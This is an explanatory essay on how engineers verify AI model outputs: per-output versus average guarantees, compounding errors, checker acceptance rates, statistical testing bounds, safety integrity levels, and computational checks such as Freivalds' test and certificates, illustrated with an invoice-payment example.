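# Guaranteeing the outputs of AI models: verification, redundancy and checking

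## What it takes to guarantee one output of an AI model

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write software, answer customers and process business documents. Developers measure how often a model is right by testing it on questions whose answers they already know. A model that scores 98% still gets about one in fifty answers wrong, and developers can't tell from the score which ones. Engineers deal with this problem using a set of methods called output verification. They may test an individual answer, prove it correct, have the model do the work several times, or limit the loss if a wrong answer goes undetected.

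Suppose a company's AI system reads 10,000 supplier invoices a day and prepares the payments, and 2% of the payments are wrong before any check. (These numbers are illustrative, as are all later ones about this company.) On a typical day, 9,800 payments are right and 200 are wrong, and the wrong ones look like the right ones. The essay *An AI Odyssey, Part 1* warns that although AI systems can greatly speed up financial tasks like this, nobody yet has a framework that gives them the reliability guarantees customary in other high-stakes engineering.

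### Why a model's output is a sample

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any text it receives, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The surrounding software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on a verification tool for language models, defines the probability of a whole response as the product of the probabilities of its steps. The user sees one draw from a distribution over many possible responses. If a model reading a particular invoice gives wrong amounts a total probability of 2%, about one in fifty readings of that invoice will be wrong.

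Engineers can reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how readily the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, so the same request should give the same response, but on shared servers it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses (recounted in tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism*, 2026). When the company made the arithmetic independent of the server's load, all 1,000 responses were identical.

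Identical responses can still be wrong. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter et al., 2026), a study of industrial uses at a maker of heating and cooling equipment, points out that a lower temperature reduces variation between runs but cannot prevent errors caused by missing or outdated associations inside the model. For example, if a model's most likely reading of one supplier's invoice layout is wrong, the model will repeat the mistake every day at temperature 0.

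### Average and per-output guarantees

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student who asks a model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but the student can't determine from that score whether 42 is correct. The score measures the probability of a correct output, averaged over questions drawn at random from a certain population and over the responses the model might draw for each one. A bound on this probability is an average guarantee. It limits the error rate over many outputs without guaranteeing that any one of them is correct, and it no longer applies if the population changes, for instance when a company that uses a model to process invoices takes on suppliers whose invoices look different.

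Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a system fails predictably on certain tasks or at random, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If the invoice company's errors all come from handwritten invoices, a clerk can take those over, but if every invoice carries the same 2% risk, the company can't tell which ones to give the clerk.

Real models show both patterns. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, at temperature 0 wherever the provider allowed it. Models that solved a task on one run often failed it on another. (In the customer-service tasks, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund.) *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that solves problems from a mathematics benchmark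 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard for it, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

A per-output guarantee must hold for the particular output, whatever the input and however the output was produced. Amit and colleagues apply the guarantee to the procedure that checks the model's answers, rather than to the model itself. They require that, for every input and every wrong answer to it, the procedure accepts the answer with at most a small probability s, even if whoever supplies the answer knows the procedure and has unlimited computing power. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how the inputs are distributed. The model may still fail to give an answer that passes, which leaves the user with no answer, but that is better than a wrong one.

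### Errors over many steps

Preparing a payment takes several steps, such as finding the supplier's name, reading the total and matching the invoice to an order. Later steps build on earlier ones. If each step succeeds with probability q and the steps fail independently, t steps all succeed with probability q^t. Ten steps at 99.8% each all succeed about 98% of the time, which would be enough to produce the company's 2% error rate. A hundred steps at 99% each all succeed only about 37% of the time.

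*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest task that a model can complete with probability s. The answer is about ln(s)/ln(q) steps, where q is the probability of getting each step right. At 99% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693, so small gains in accuracy per step make much longer tasks possible.

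All this assumes that errors are independent, and real errors often are not. Without independence, a 99% success rate per step is compatible with very different numbers of flawless hundred-step runs. The errors could fill every step of one run in a hundred and leave the other 99 flawless, or each run could contain exactly one error, so that none is flawless. Freeman and colleagues, who give the same formula, therefore treat it as an aid to intuition and not as a bound.

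Sinha and colleagues studied how the error rate changes during a task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running sum as the words came in one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But among those that answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error in more than half its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy per step declined partly because the text grew longer, which had an effect even when everything in it was correct. Accuracy declined further when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. This second effect cannot cause the first error in a run, but it can turn one error into many. It did not affect models that reason in writing before they answer.

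In office work, failures cluster. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit real documents, including a non-profit's accounting ledger, and then undo each edit, so that a perfect model would restore the original. After ten such round trips, the three best models had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. About 80% of the damage came from a few round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points on a 100-point scale. Claude 4.6 Opus had a failure of this size on the first round trip in 13.7% of runs. If such failures occurred independently at that rate on every round trip, 77% of runs would have had one by the tenth, but only 49.7% did. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation gives 49%, and the actual share was 38.1%. Some documents are evidently much riskier than others, and most models handled Python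 code almost without loss. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that the test setting was constrained and that production systems can mitigate the degradation.

Long tasks are still achievable even though errors compound across steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a run that completed more than a million dependent steps without a mistake by voting among repeated answers at each step.

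### What a check adds

Before anyone can check a payment, someone has to write a specification, which states what makes a payment correct. For the invoice company, it might require that the amount equal the invoice total, that the bank account be the one on file for the supplier, and that the company not have paid the invoice already. A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output, whether a program, a model or a person carries it out. It can accept a wrong output (false acceptance) or reject a correct one (false rejection).

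Let p be the chance that an output is correct before the check, a the chance that a correct output passes, and b the chance that a wrong one passes. Outputs that are correct and pass make up a share pa of the total, and outputs that are wrong and pass make up (1 − p)b. The chance that an accepted output is correct is therefore

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose the company's check accepts 99% of correct outputs (a = 0.99) and 10% of wrong ones (b = 0.10). If the system gets 98% of invoices right (p = 0.98), then 99.8% of the outputs that pass the check are correct. But suppose 100 of the day's invoices are hard, perhaps because they are faded scans, and the system gets 30% of those right. With the same check, only 81% of the accepted outputs for those invoices are correct.

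| Invoices | Correct before the check | Wrong before the check | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Accepted payments that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 ordinary | 9,770 | 130 | 9,672 | 13 | 99.9% |
| 100 hard | 30 | 70 | 30 | 7 | 81% |
| All 10,000 | 9,800 | 200 | 9,702 | 20 | 99.8% |

One percent of the invoices accounts for about a third of the wrong payments that get through. Passing a check multiplies the odds that an output is correct by a/b, here 9.9, so odds of 49 to 1 become 485 to 1, but odds of 3 to 7 become about 4 to 1. The 99.8% is again an average, so a clerk can't rely on it for an accepted payment from a faded scan.

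It also follows that a check helps only if a is greater than b. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the accuracy without a check. Iyengar calls the formula's result for a given problem the "precision ceiling", because drawing new answers until one passes makes a system more likely to have an answer to submit but doesn't make that answer more likely to be correct. Some common checks raise the odds very little. Iyengar analysed eight language models' verdicts on answers to a set of mathematics problems and found that the models accepted, on average, 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. A check with those rates would take the invoice company from 98% accuracy to 98.9% among accepted outputs.

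The values of a and b also depend on the problem and on the model being checked. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that models acting as checkers recognise correct answers less often on hard problems, so the 81% for hard invoices is probably too favourable. They also found that the errors of stronger models are harder to detect. Iyengar saw the same with a standard set of programming tests, which let through 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. Upgrading the model can therefore let more errors through. If a new model halves the company's errors to 100 a day but b rises from 0.10 to 0.25, 25 wrong payments get through instead of 20. Engineers who change the model therefore have to measure a and b again.

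False rejections barely affect the formula's result, but someone has to handle them. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 current models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, these programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall. With a = 0.70 and b = 0.04, 99.9% of the company's accepted payments would be correct, but 2,940 correct payments a day would have to wait for a clerk.

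If b, the probability of accepting a wrong output, is zero, every accepted output is correct, however often the model is wrong. If b is at most one in a million for every possible wrong output, an accepted output is about 99.99% likely to be correct, even on inputs where the model is right only 1% of the time. This is why Amit and colleagues bound the probability of false acceptance, and why an average value of b measured on a test set can't replace that bound.

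Few tasks allow a bound that strong, and engineers use four kinds of assurance. A proof shows, by logic or exact computation, that an output meets its specification. A statistical bound limits the share of wrong outputs among many, provided new inputs resemble those used to measure it. Procedural safeguards, such as repeated runs or a second reviewer, can make errors rarer but don't establish whether a particular output is correct. Compensation doesn't correct a wrong output, but it obliges someone to make good the loss.

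## Setting an error target and finding out whether it is met

### From the cost of an error to a target

Whether 99.8% is good enough depends on how many outputs there are and what a wrong one costs. Suppose the invoice company works 250 days a year, so it handles 2.5 million invoices, and each wrong payment that gets out costs it $400 on average in staff time and unrecovered money. With the check from the earlier example, 20 wrong payments a day get through, at a cost of $2 million a year. If the managers are willing to lose $100,000 a year, they can tolerate 250 wrong payments, or one in 10,000. In general, the tolerable error rate is

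L / (N × C),

where L is the acceptable yearly loss, N the number of outputs a year and C the average cost of a wrong one.

An average cost can hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the harm from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. The company needs a separate target for its worst errors. If it can accept sending a million dollars to a stranger's account once in ten years, its target for that error is one in 25 million payments.

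Safety engineers do the same division. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety equipment, such as a device that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. As Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains, engineers derive the device's permitted failure probability from how often it has to act and how often a hazardous event is tolerable. If it has to act once a year and one accident in 5,000 years is tolerable, it may fail one time in 5,000. The standard sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives the bands for devices that have to act at most once a year:

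| Level | Probability of a dangerous failure when the device has to act |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The company's target of one in 10,000 lies on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. A shutdown device with that failure probability would fail about once in 10,000 years if it were needed once a year. The company makes about 10,000 payments each working day, so it would still send out one wrong payment a day on average.

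For equipment that runs continuously, engineers limit failures per hour instead. In civil aviation, the limit for a critical system is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such a strict limit is reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of that system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

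### The rule of three

To find out whether it meets its target, the company can have clerks compare a random sample of payments with the original invoices. Suppose they examine n payments and find no errors. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, a sample this clean has probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, so

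n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system with an error rate of 3/n or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, since that chance also depends on what the company knew beforehand.

A target of one error in 10,000 payments therefore requires checking 30,000 payments and finding no errors, and a target of one in a million requires checking three million. At two minutes per payment, a clerk would need 1,000 hours for the first target and 100,000 hours for the second.

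Finding one error among 30,000 payments raises the upper bound on the error rate from one in 10,000 to about one in 6,300. If n payments are checked and the error rate is p, the probability of finding at most one error is about e^(−np)(1 + np), which falls to 5% when np is 4.74.

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Sample that shows a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Sample that shows a rate below 1 in a million |
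|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 | 10.5 million |

The company has to choose the sample size in advance. If it plans to test 30,000 payments but extends the test to 47,400 after finding one error, a system that makes one error in 10,000 payments will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

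A system that meets the target can also fail the test. One that errs on average once in 30,000 payments, a third of the target rate, has only a 37% chance of processing 30,000 payments without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need an error rate of about one in 285,000. A company that tests only the minimum sample therefore needs a system far better than the target to be likely to pass.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

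To check its target for million-dollar errors, the company would need 75 million payments without one, which is 30 years' worth. Aviation faces the same problem on a larger scale. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure must then be about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

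Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to try extrapolating how much a program improves as testers fix the bugs they find. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Having three teams write separate versions and taking a majority vote on the outputs doesn't solve the problem either. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But confirming independence at that level requires testing long enough to observe joint failures, and voting was supposed to avoid that impractical amount of testing.

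Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine prior beliefs with new evidence. If an observer knows nothing about a program beforehand and sees it run for a thousand hours without failing, they should give it only an even chance of running another thousand. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours, they must either watch it run for a billion hours without failing or have strong reasons for confidence beforehand.

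According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini note that aviation's one-in-a-billion limit excluded software faults, and that the certification guidelines of the time set no numerical limit for software errors because no method of estimating them was trustworthy enough.

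Littlewood and Strigini then consider what evidence can supplement testing. A simple design leaves less room for mistakes, and a small change to a proven product is less risky than a new one. A good track record gives limited assurance. Even if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should put its chance of succeeding again at only 11/12. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the proof may contain an error and the specification may not fit the real world. Littlewood and Strigini expect only a modest gain from combining such evidence. Engineers now often combine it in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable.

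Their more practical advice is to design the surrounding system so that complex software doesn't need to be extremely reliable, for example by adding a simple, separate safety mechanism. British guidelines for nuclear power did not let engineers assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. The advice suits AI systems because language models are complex and users often can't tell how much a new version differs from the last. The invoice company could have its bank hold every payment above $50,000 to a new account until a person approves it.

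AI systems that produce separate outputs can be tested faster than flight software. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a month in service, and testers can run one every tenth of a second, the million-year test would take 16 days. A company can likewise run a model on years of old invoices in a short time, but it still has to know the right answers. If a program can work them out, millions of trials are feasible, but if clerks have to do it, tens of thousands may be the limit.

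To save work, the company could calculate how often wrong payments will be accepted by multiplying the model's error rate by the share of wrong payments that the check lets through. If the model gets 2% of payments wrong and the check lets through one wrong payment in 10,000, only two payments in a million will be both wrong and accepted. The company could support the figure for the check by showing that it rejects 30,000 wrong payments out of 30,000. But at a 2% error rate, clerks would have to go through 1.5 million payments to find that many wrong ones. Planting artificial errors is much quicker, but the result is then reliable only to the extent that they resemble the model's real errors.

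### How consistently current models succeed

Published tests of AI models are far too small to show error rates of one in 10,000, but they do show how often a model that can do a task does it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four variants, and each model answered every question six times. The paper used these answers to estimate how often a model would be right on all four of four tries at one question, and on all 16 tries if it answered each of the four variants in a group four times.

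| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all right | All 16 tries right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail on everyday questions, because the test includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same few questions wrong on almost every try. It answers 92.4% of questions correctly on all 16 tries, compared with the 70% expected if its errors were independent. Running the model again on the questions it consistently gets wrong would not reveal the error.

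On hard tasks, results vary more between runs. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had seven models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks five times each. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but in all five attempts on only 9. GPT-6 Astra earned it at least once on 36 tasks and in all five attempts on 15. A user who can test several attempts and keep the best would choose Claude Opus 5.5, while one who has to rely on a single attempt might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

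The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues suggests that consistency is improving slowly as models get better. For each task, they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. The average was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures, improved only a little over 24 months of releases. The researchers accept that a perfect model would automatically be reliable, but they point out that today's models are far from perfect.

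*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports more favourable results from a later experiment, in which models diagnosed faults in computer systems, with three runs per case. Replacing the model Luna with the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but it cut the share solved on some runs and not others from 32–36% to 7–8%. The stronger model therefore mainly improved reliability, at least in this kind of work.

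Runs that succeed can still differ in detail. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) analyses 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents usually picked the same tools in the same order but gave them different inputs, and this variation had no significant effect on success. This may not hold for payments, where the inputs include the amount and the account number.

### What invalidates a measured rate

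An error rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test inputs must be statistically representative of those in actual use, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than another. Small changes to a question can greatly affect how often language models fail. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on groups of four similar questions. In one group, 15 of the models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed answers, compared with 11 for the other three variants combined.

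The model may also change. Before Kelly and colleagues could evaluate Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google had retired it and was routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A customer who had measured the old model's error rate would have been using a different model without changing anything. *GardenBench* (2026) is a set of tests designed to catch such changes. It costs less than $50 to run, so users can repeat it daily. After any change to the model, the prompt or the surrounding software, the company has to restart its count of n error-free payments.

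The answers used to check a model's outputs are sometimes wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular customer-service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Labelling mistakes matter more as the target gets stricter. If the company's clerks wrongly object to one correct payment in 1,000, a sample of 30,000 will produce about 30 false alarms, compared with three real errors at the target rate. Rechecking the flagged payments can clear up the false alarms, but it won't reveal errors that the clerks missed. If they miss one error in five, the upper bound on the error rate after they find no errors in a sample is 3.75/n rather than 3/n.

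Finally, a model may have seen the test during training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce reference solutions or exact details of some SWE-bench Verified problems. Vrdoljak and colleagues therefore keep 76 of their 100 tasks private. Similarly, the invoice company can't test on invoices that it used to refine the prompt or to calibrate a confidence threshold.

### Random audits in operation

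Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations over time, because reliability can decline unnoticed. A company can do this by auditing its real work. Suppose a clerk at the invoice company checks 120 randomly chosen accepted payments a day, comparing each with the invoice, the order and the supplier's records. The sample reflects the current invoices and model, and that day's invoices cannot have been in any model's training data.

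A year of audits covers 30,000 payments, so a year without errors supports the target of one in 10,000. But that is an average over the year, and the system may have deteriorated last month. The most recent 25 days provide only 3,000 audits, enough for a bound of one in 1,000 if they find no errors. Large changes show up sooner. If the error rate suddenly rises to 1%, the clerk has a 70% chance of finding at least one error on the first day. If it rises to 0.1%, the clerk needs 25 days to have a 95% chance of finding one.

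Complaints can't replace random selection, because an underpaid supplier will call, but an overpaid one may not. The company can still audit risky payments more heavily. In the earlier example, 7 of the day's 37 accepted payments from hard invoices are wrong. A simple random sample of 120 would include one of the 37 only about every other day. The clerk could instead audit all 37, along with 83 of the ordinary payments. To estimate the overall error rate, the company must then weight each group's error rate by its share of accepted payments. Here the weighted estimate averages 0.2%, whereas dividing the errors found by 120 would give about 6%.

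Clerks handle the rejected payments anyway. If they record which ones were wrong, the company can track b, the share of wrong outputs that pass the check, by combining that number with the audit's estimate of wrong payments that got through.

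## Checking an answer by computation

For some tasks, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. A person looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 might try dividing by two dozen primes, but one multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 is a solution. When checking is this easy, even an unreliable AI system is useful. Cook argues in *Automation and Validation* that a system that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if its users can identify which answers are wrong.

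### Freivalds' test

Multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers) A and B in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, which is a billion when n is 1,000. Suppose a model supplies a third matrix, C, as the product. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check C without computing AB:

1. Flip a coin n times and write the results as a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
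3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if steps 2 and 3 end with the same column.

Multiplying an n × n matrix by a single column takes n² multiplications. One round of the test does this three times, so it takes three million multiplications when n is 1,000. A correct product always passes the test.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose C has 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and the checker misses the error. If r is (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), so the checker rejects C. Two of the four possible columns of 0s and 1s, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the error.

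A wrong product C passes one round with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say d in row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. The jth coin flip contributes either 0 or d to entry i of Dr. Whatever the other flips are, the two possible values of that entry differ by d, so at most one of them is zero. With new coin flips each time, a wrong product passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2^20, which is less than one in a million. For n = 1,000, the 20 rounds take about 6% of the work of computing the product.

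The only randomness in this argument comes from the checker's coin flips. The argument doesn't depend on which matrices people usually multiply or which mistakes the model usually makes, so it gives a per-output guarantee. The guarantee holds even if a hostile producer knows the test and has unlimited computing power, as long as the producer can't predict the flips. The checker must flip the coins after receiving C, because a producer who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C. The arithmetic must also be exact. If the computer rounds its results, the checker has to tolerate small differences, so small errors can pass.

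A random test can also check algebra. Suppose a model simplifies a long formula in x, and both versions are polynomials of degree 10 or less. If they aren't equivalent, they agree for at most ten values of x. A checker who picks x at random from a million whole numbers and compares the two results will miss the error with probability at most one in 100,000. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives the same bound for polynomials in several variables.

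### Certificates, program checking and interactive proofs

A producer can make checking easier by delivering a certificate, which is extra information that shows why the answer is right. Suppose a model outputs 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462. Two divisions confirm that 21 divides both numbers but don't rule out a larger common divisor. If the model also supplies the multipliers 7 and −3, the checker can confirm that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21.

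Computer scientists such as Ross McConnell and Kurt Mehlhorn use the term "certifying algorithms" for programs that deliver a certificate with every answer. A negative answer can have a certificate too. Suppose a manager asks whether the staff can be split into two teams so that no two people who quarrel are on the same team. If they can, the certificate is the split itself. If they can't, the certificate is a ring of an odd number of people in which each quarrels with the next, because any division of such a ring puts two people who quarrel on the same team. If the checking program is correct, a wrong answer can't pass this kind of check, however it was produced. Cook lists optimisation, solving equations and finding prime numbers as tasks that have certificates.

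Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed program checking, which tests a program's answer by asking the same program related questions. Suppose a program compares two wiring diagrams and reports that they show different circuits, rather than one circuit with its parts renamed. The checker secretly flips a coin to pick one of the diagrams, renames its parts at random and asks the program whether the result matches the first diagram. If the circuits are different, a correct program will answer yes when the coin picked the first diagram and no when it picked the second. If they are the same, the renamed diagram doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program's answer has a one-in-two chance of not matching the coin flip. After twenty rounds, a wrong answer has less than one chance in a million of passing. A failed check proves that the program has a bug, though its original answer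 may still be right. The method suits problems in which answers to different questions constrain one another.

Interactive proofs are more general, because the checker, called the verifier, can ask the producer any kind of question. In principle they cover every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, although the producer may need enormous computing power. Amit and colleagues, who use interactive proofs to bound false acceptance, also require that some honest producer can get every correct answer accepted. The verifier is a simple program that people write by hand and prove reliable. It must need less computation than the producer, since otherwise it could solve the problem itself.

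Amit and colleagues call a model self-proving if it can convince such a verifier of its own answers. Its success rate is only an average over inputs. If it convinces the verifier 95% of the time, and the verifier accepts any given wrong answer with probability at most one in a million, at least 94.9999% of the model's answers are correct. When the model fails to convince the verifier, the user can ask again or find a better model. Amit and colleagues trained a model to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers. They propose two training methods: training the model to imitate records of successful proofs, and rewarding it whenever the verifier accepts. Developers have since widely adopted the second method to train language models on tasks with checkable answers.

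Many practical systems offer arguments, a slightly weaker guarantee than proofs. Proofs hold against any producer, while arguments hold only against producers with limited computing power. *VRMaaS* (2026) makes this distinction in applying these techniques to a service that scores AI outputs.

All these methods need an exact definition of a correct answer. No formula defines the correct reading of a faded scan, so the invoice company has to use checks that catch some errors and miss others.

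### What simple rules catch

Cook describes consistency checks as easy to implement, and as necessary but not sufficient. Correct outputs always pass them, but some wrong outputs do too.

Suppose a supplier bills the company for 40 filters at $12.50 and 10 hoses at $18, plus 10% tax, for a total of $748. A sum check recalculates the total from the lines and compares it with the total the model read from the page. A second check compares the items, quantities, prices and total with the company's purchase order.

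| Error | Sum check | Match with the order |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the total as $784 | Catches it | Catches it |
| The model skips the hoses and calculates a total of $550 itself | Misses it | Catches it |
| The supplier bills for 50 filters, and the invoice adds up | Misses it | Catches it |
| The supplier delivers only 30 filters but bills for 40 | Misses it | Misses it |
| The supplier sends the same invoice twice | Misses it | Misses it, unless the order shows earlier bills |
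| The model copies the wrong bank account | Misses it | Misses it |

The sum check is guaranteed to catch an error if exactly one of the amounts in a sum is wrong, whatever caused the mistake. It can miss two errors that cancel out, and it is useless if the model calculates the total instead of reading it. The designer of the system has to make sure that the total comes from the page.

Catching the last three errors requires other records: what arrived at the warehouse, which invoices the company has already paid, and which account each supplier uses. Each new rule covers only errors that someone thought of, and it can also reject valid invoices. For example, an invoice with a legitimate delivery charge won't match the order, so a clerk will have to look at it.

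### Testing programs

When the output is a program, the usual check is to run it. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues compare two kinds of test for a function that sorts lists. A unit test runs the function on a particular example, and might confirm that it turns [1, 3, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. A property-based test checks a general rule, in this case that no element of the result is larger than the next one, on many automatically generated lists. This can uncover cases that the programmer never considered. But a function that always returned an empty list would pass this test, even though it would fail the unit test. A complete specification would also require the result to contain the same elements as the original list.

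Some properties are easy to state and cover most of what users need. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of compression software, where compressing and then decompressing data must return exactly the original. For a payment system, a property might be that money can't disappear during a transfer or that the system can't charge for the same transaction twice.

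If a program passes a property-based test on 1,000 random inputs, the rule of three puts its average failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for inputs generated in the same way. Freivalds' test gives a much stronger guarantee with only 20 random columns because every wrong matrix product fails on at least half of all possible columns, whereas a faulty program may fail on only one input in a billion.

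If there are few possible inputs, a tester can try them all. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so testing them all can settle whether it adds correctly, though not whether it is fast enough or uses too much power.

A company replacing an old program can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Nobody has to work out the right answers by hand, so the comparison can cover millions of past invoices. But it reveals only differences. If the old program rounds tax incorrectly and the new one copies its method, both will produce the same wrong amount. If the new program corrects the mistake, every corrected amount will show up as a difference that someone has to investigate.

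Testing is hardest when nobody has written down the rules. A program that applies a discount twice produces a wrong amount without crashing or displaying an error message, a mistake programmers call a logic bug. Language models can help by guessing the rules. Maaz and colleagues built an agent that reads a program's code and documentation, works out which properties the program should have and tests them. Using Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, the agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 popular Python packages. The researchers reviewed 50 of these and judged 56% valid. Among the reports that the model scored highest, 86% were valid. One report described a function in the numerical library NumPy that sometimes returned negative numbers when it should have returned only positive ones.

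Another report was wrong because the agent had incorrectly guessed that a function for calculating the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. For some years in the Julian calendar it didn't, and the library's maintainers replied that this was intended. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. The simplest methods worked best, so a team can reasonably try a simple set-up before building an elaborate one.

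### The ceiling on retrying

When an answer fails a check, the model can try again. But if wrong answers sometimes pass the check, an answer accepted after retries is no more likely to be correct than one accepted on the first try. Iyengar calls this limit the precision ceiling.
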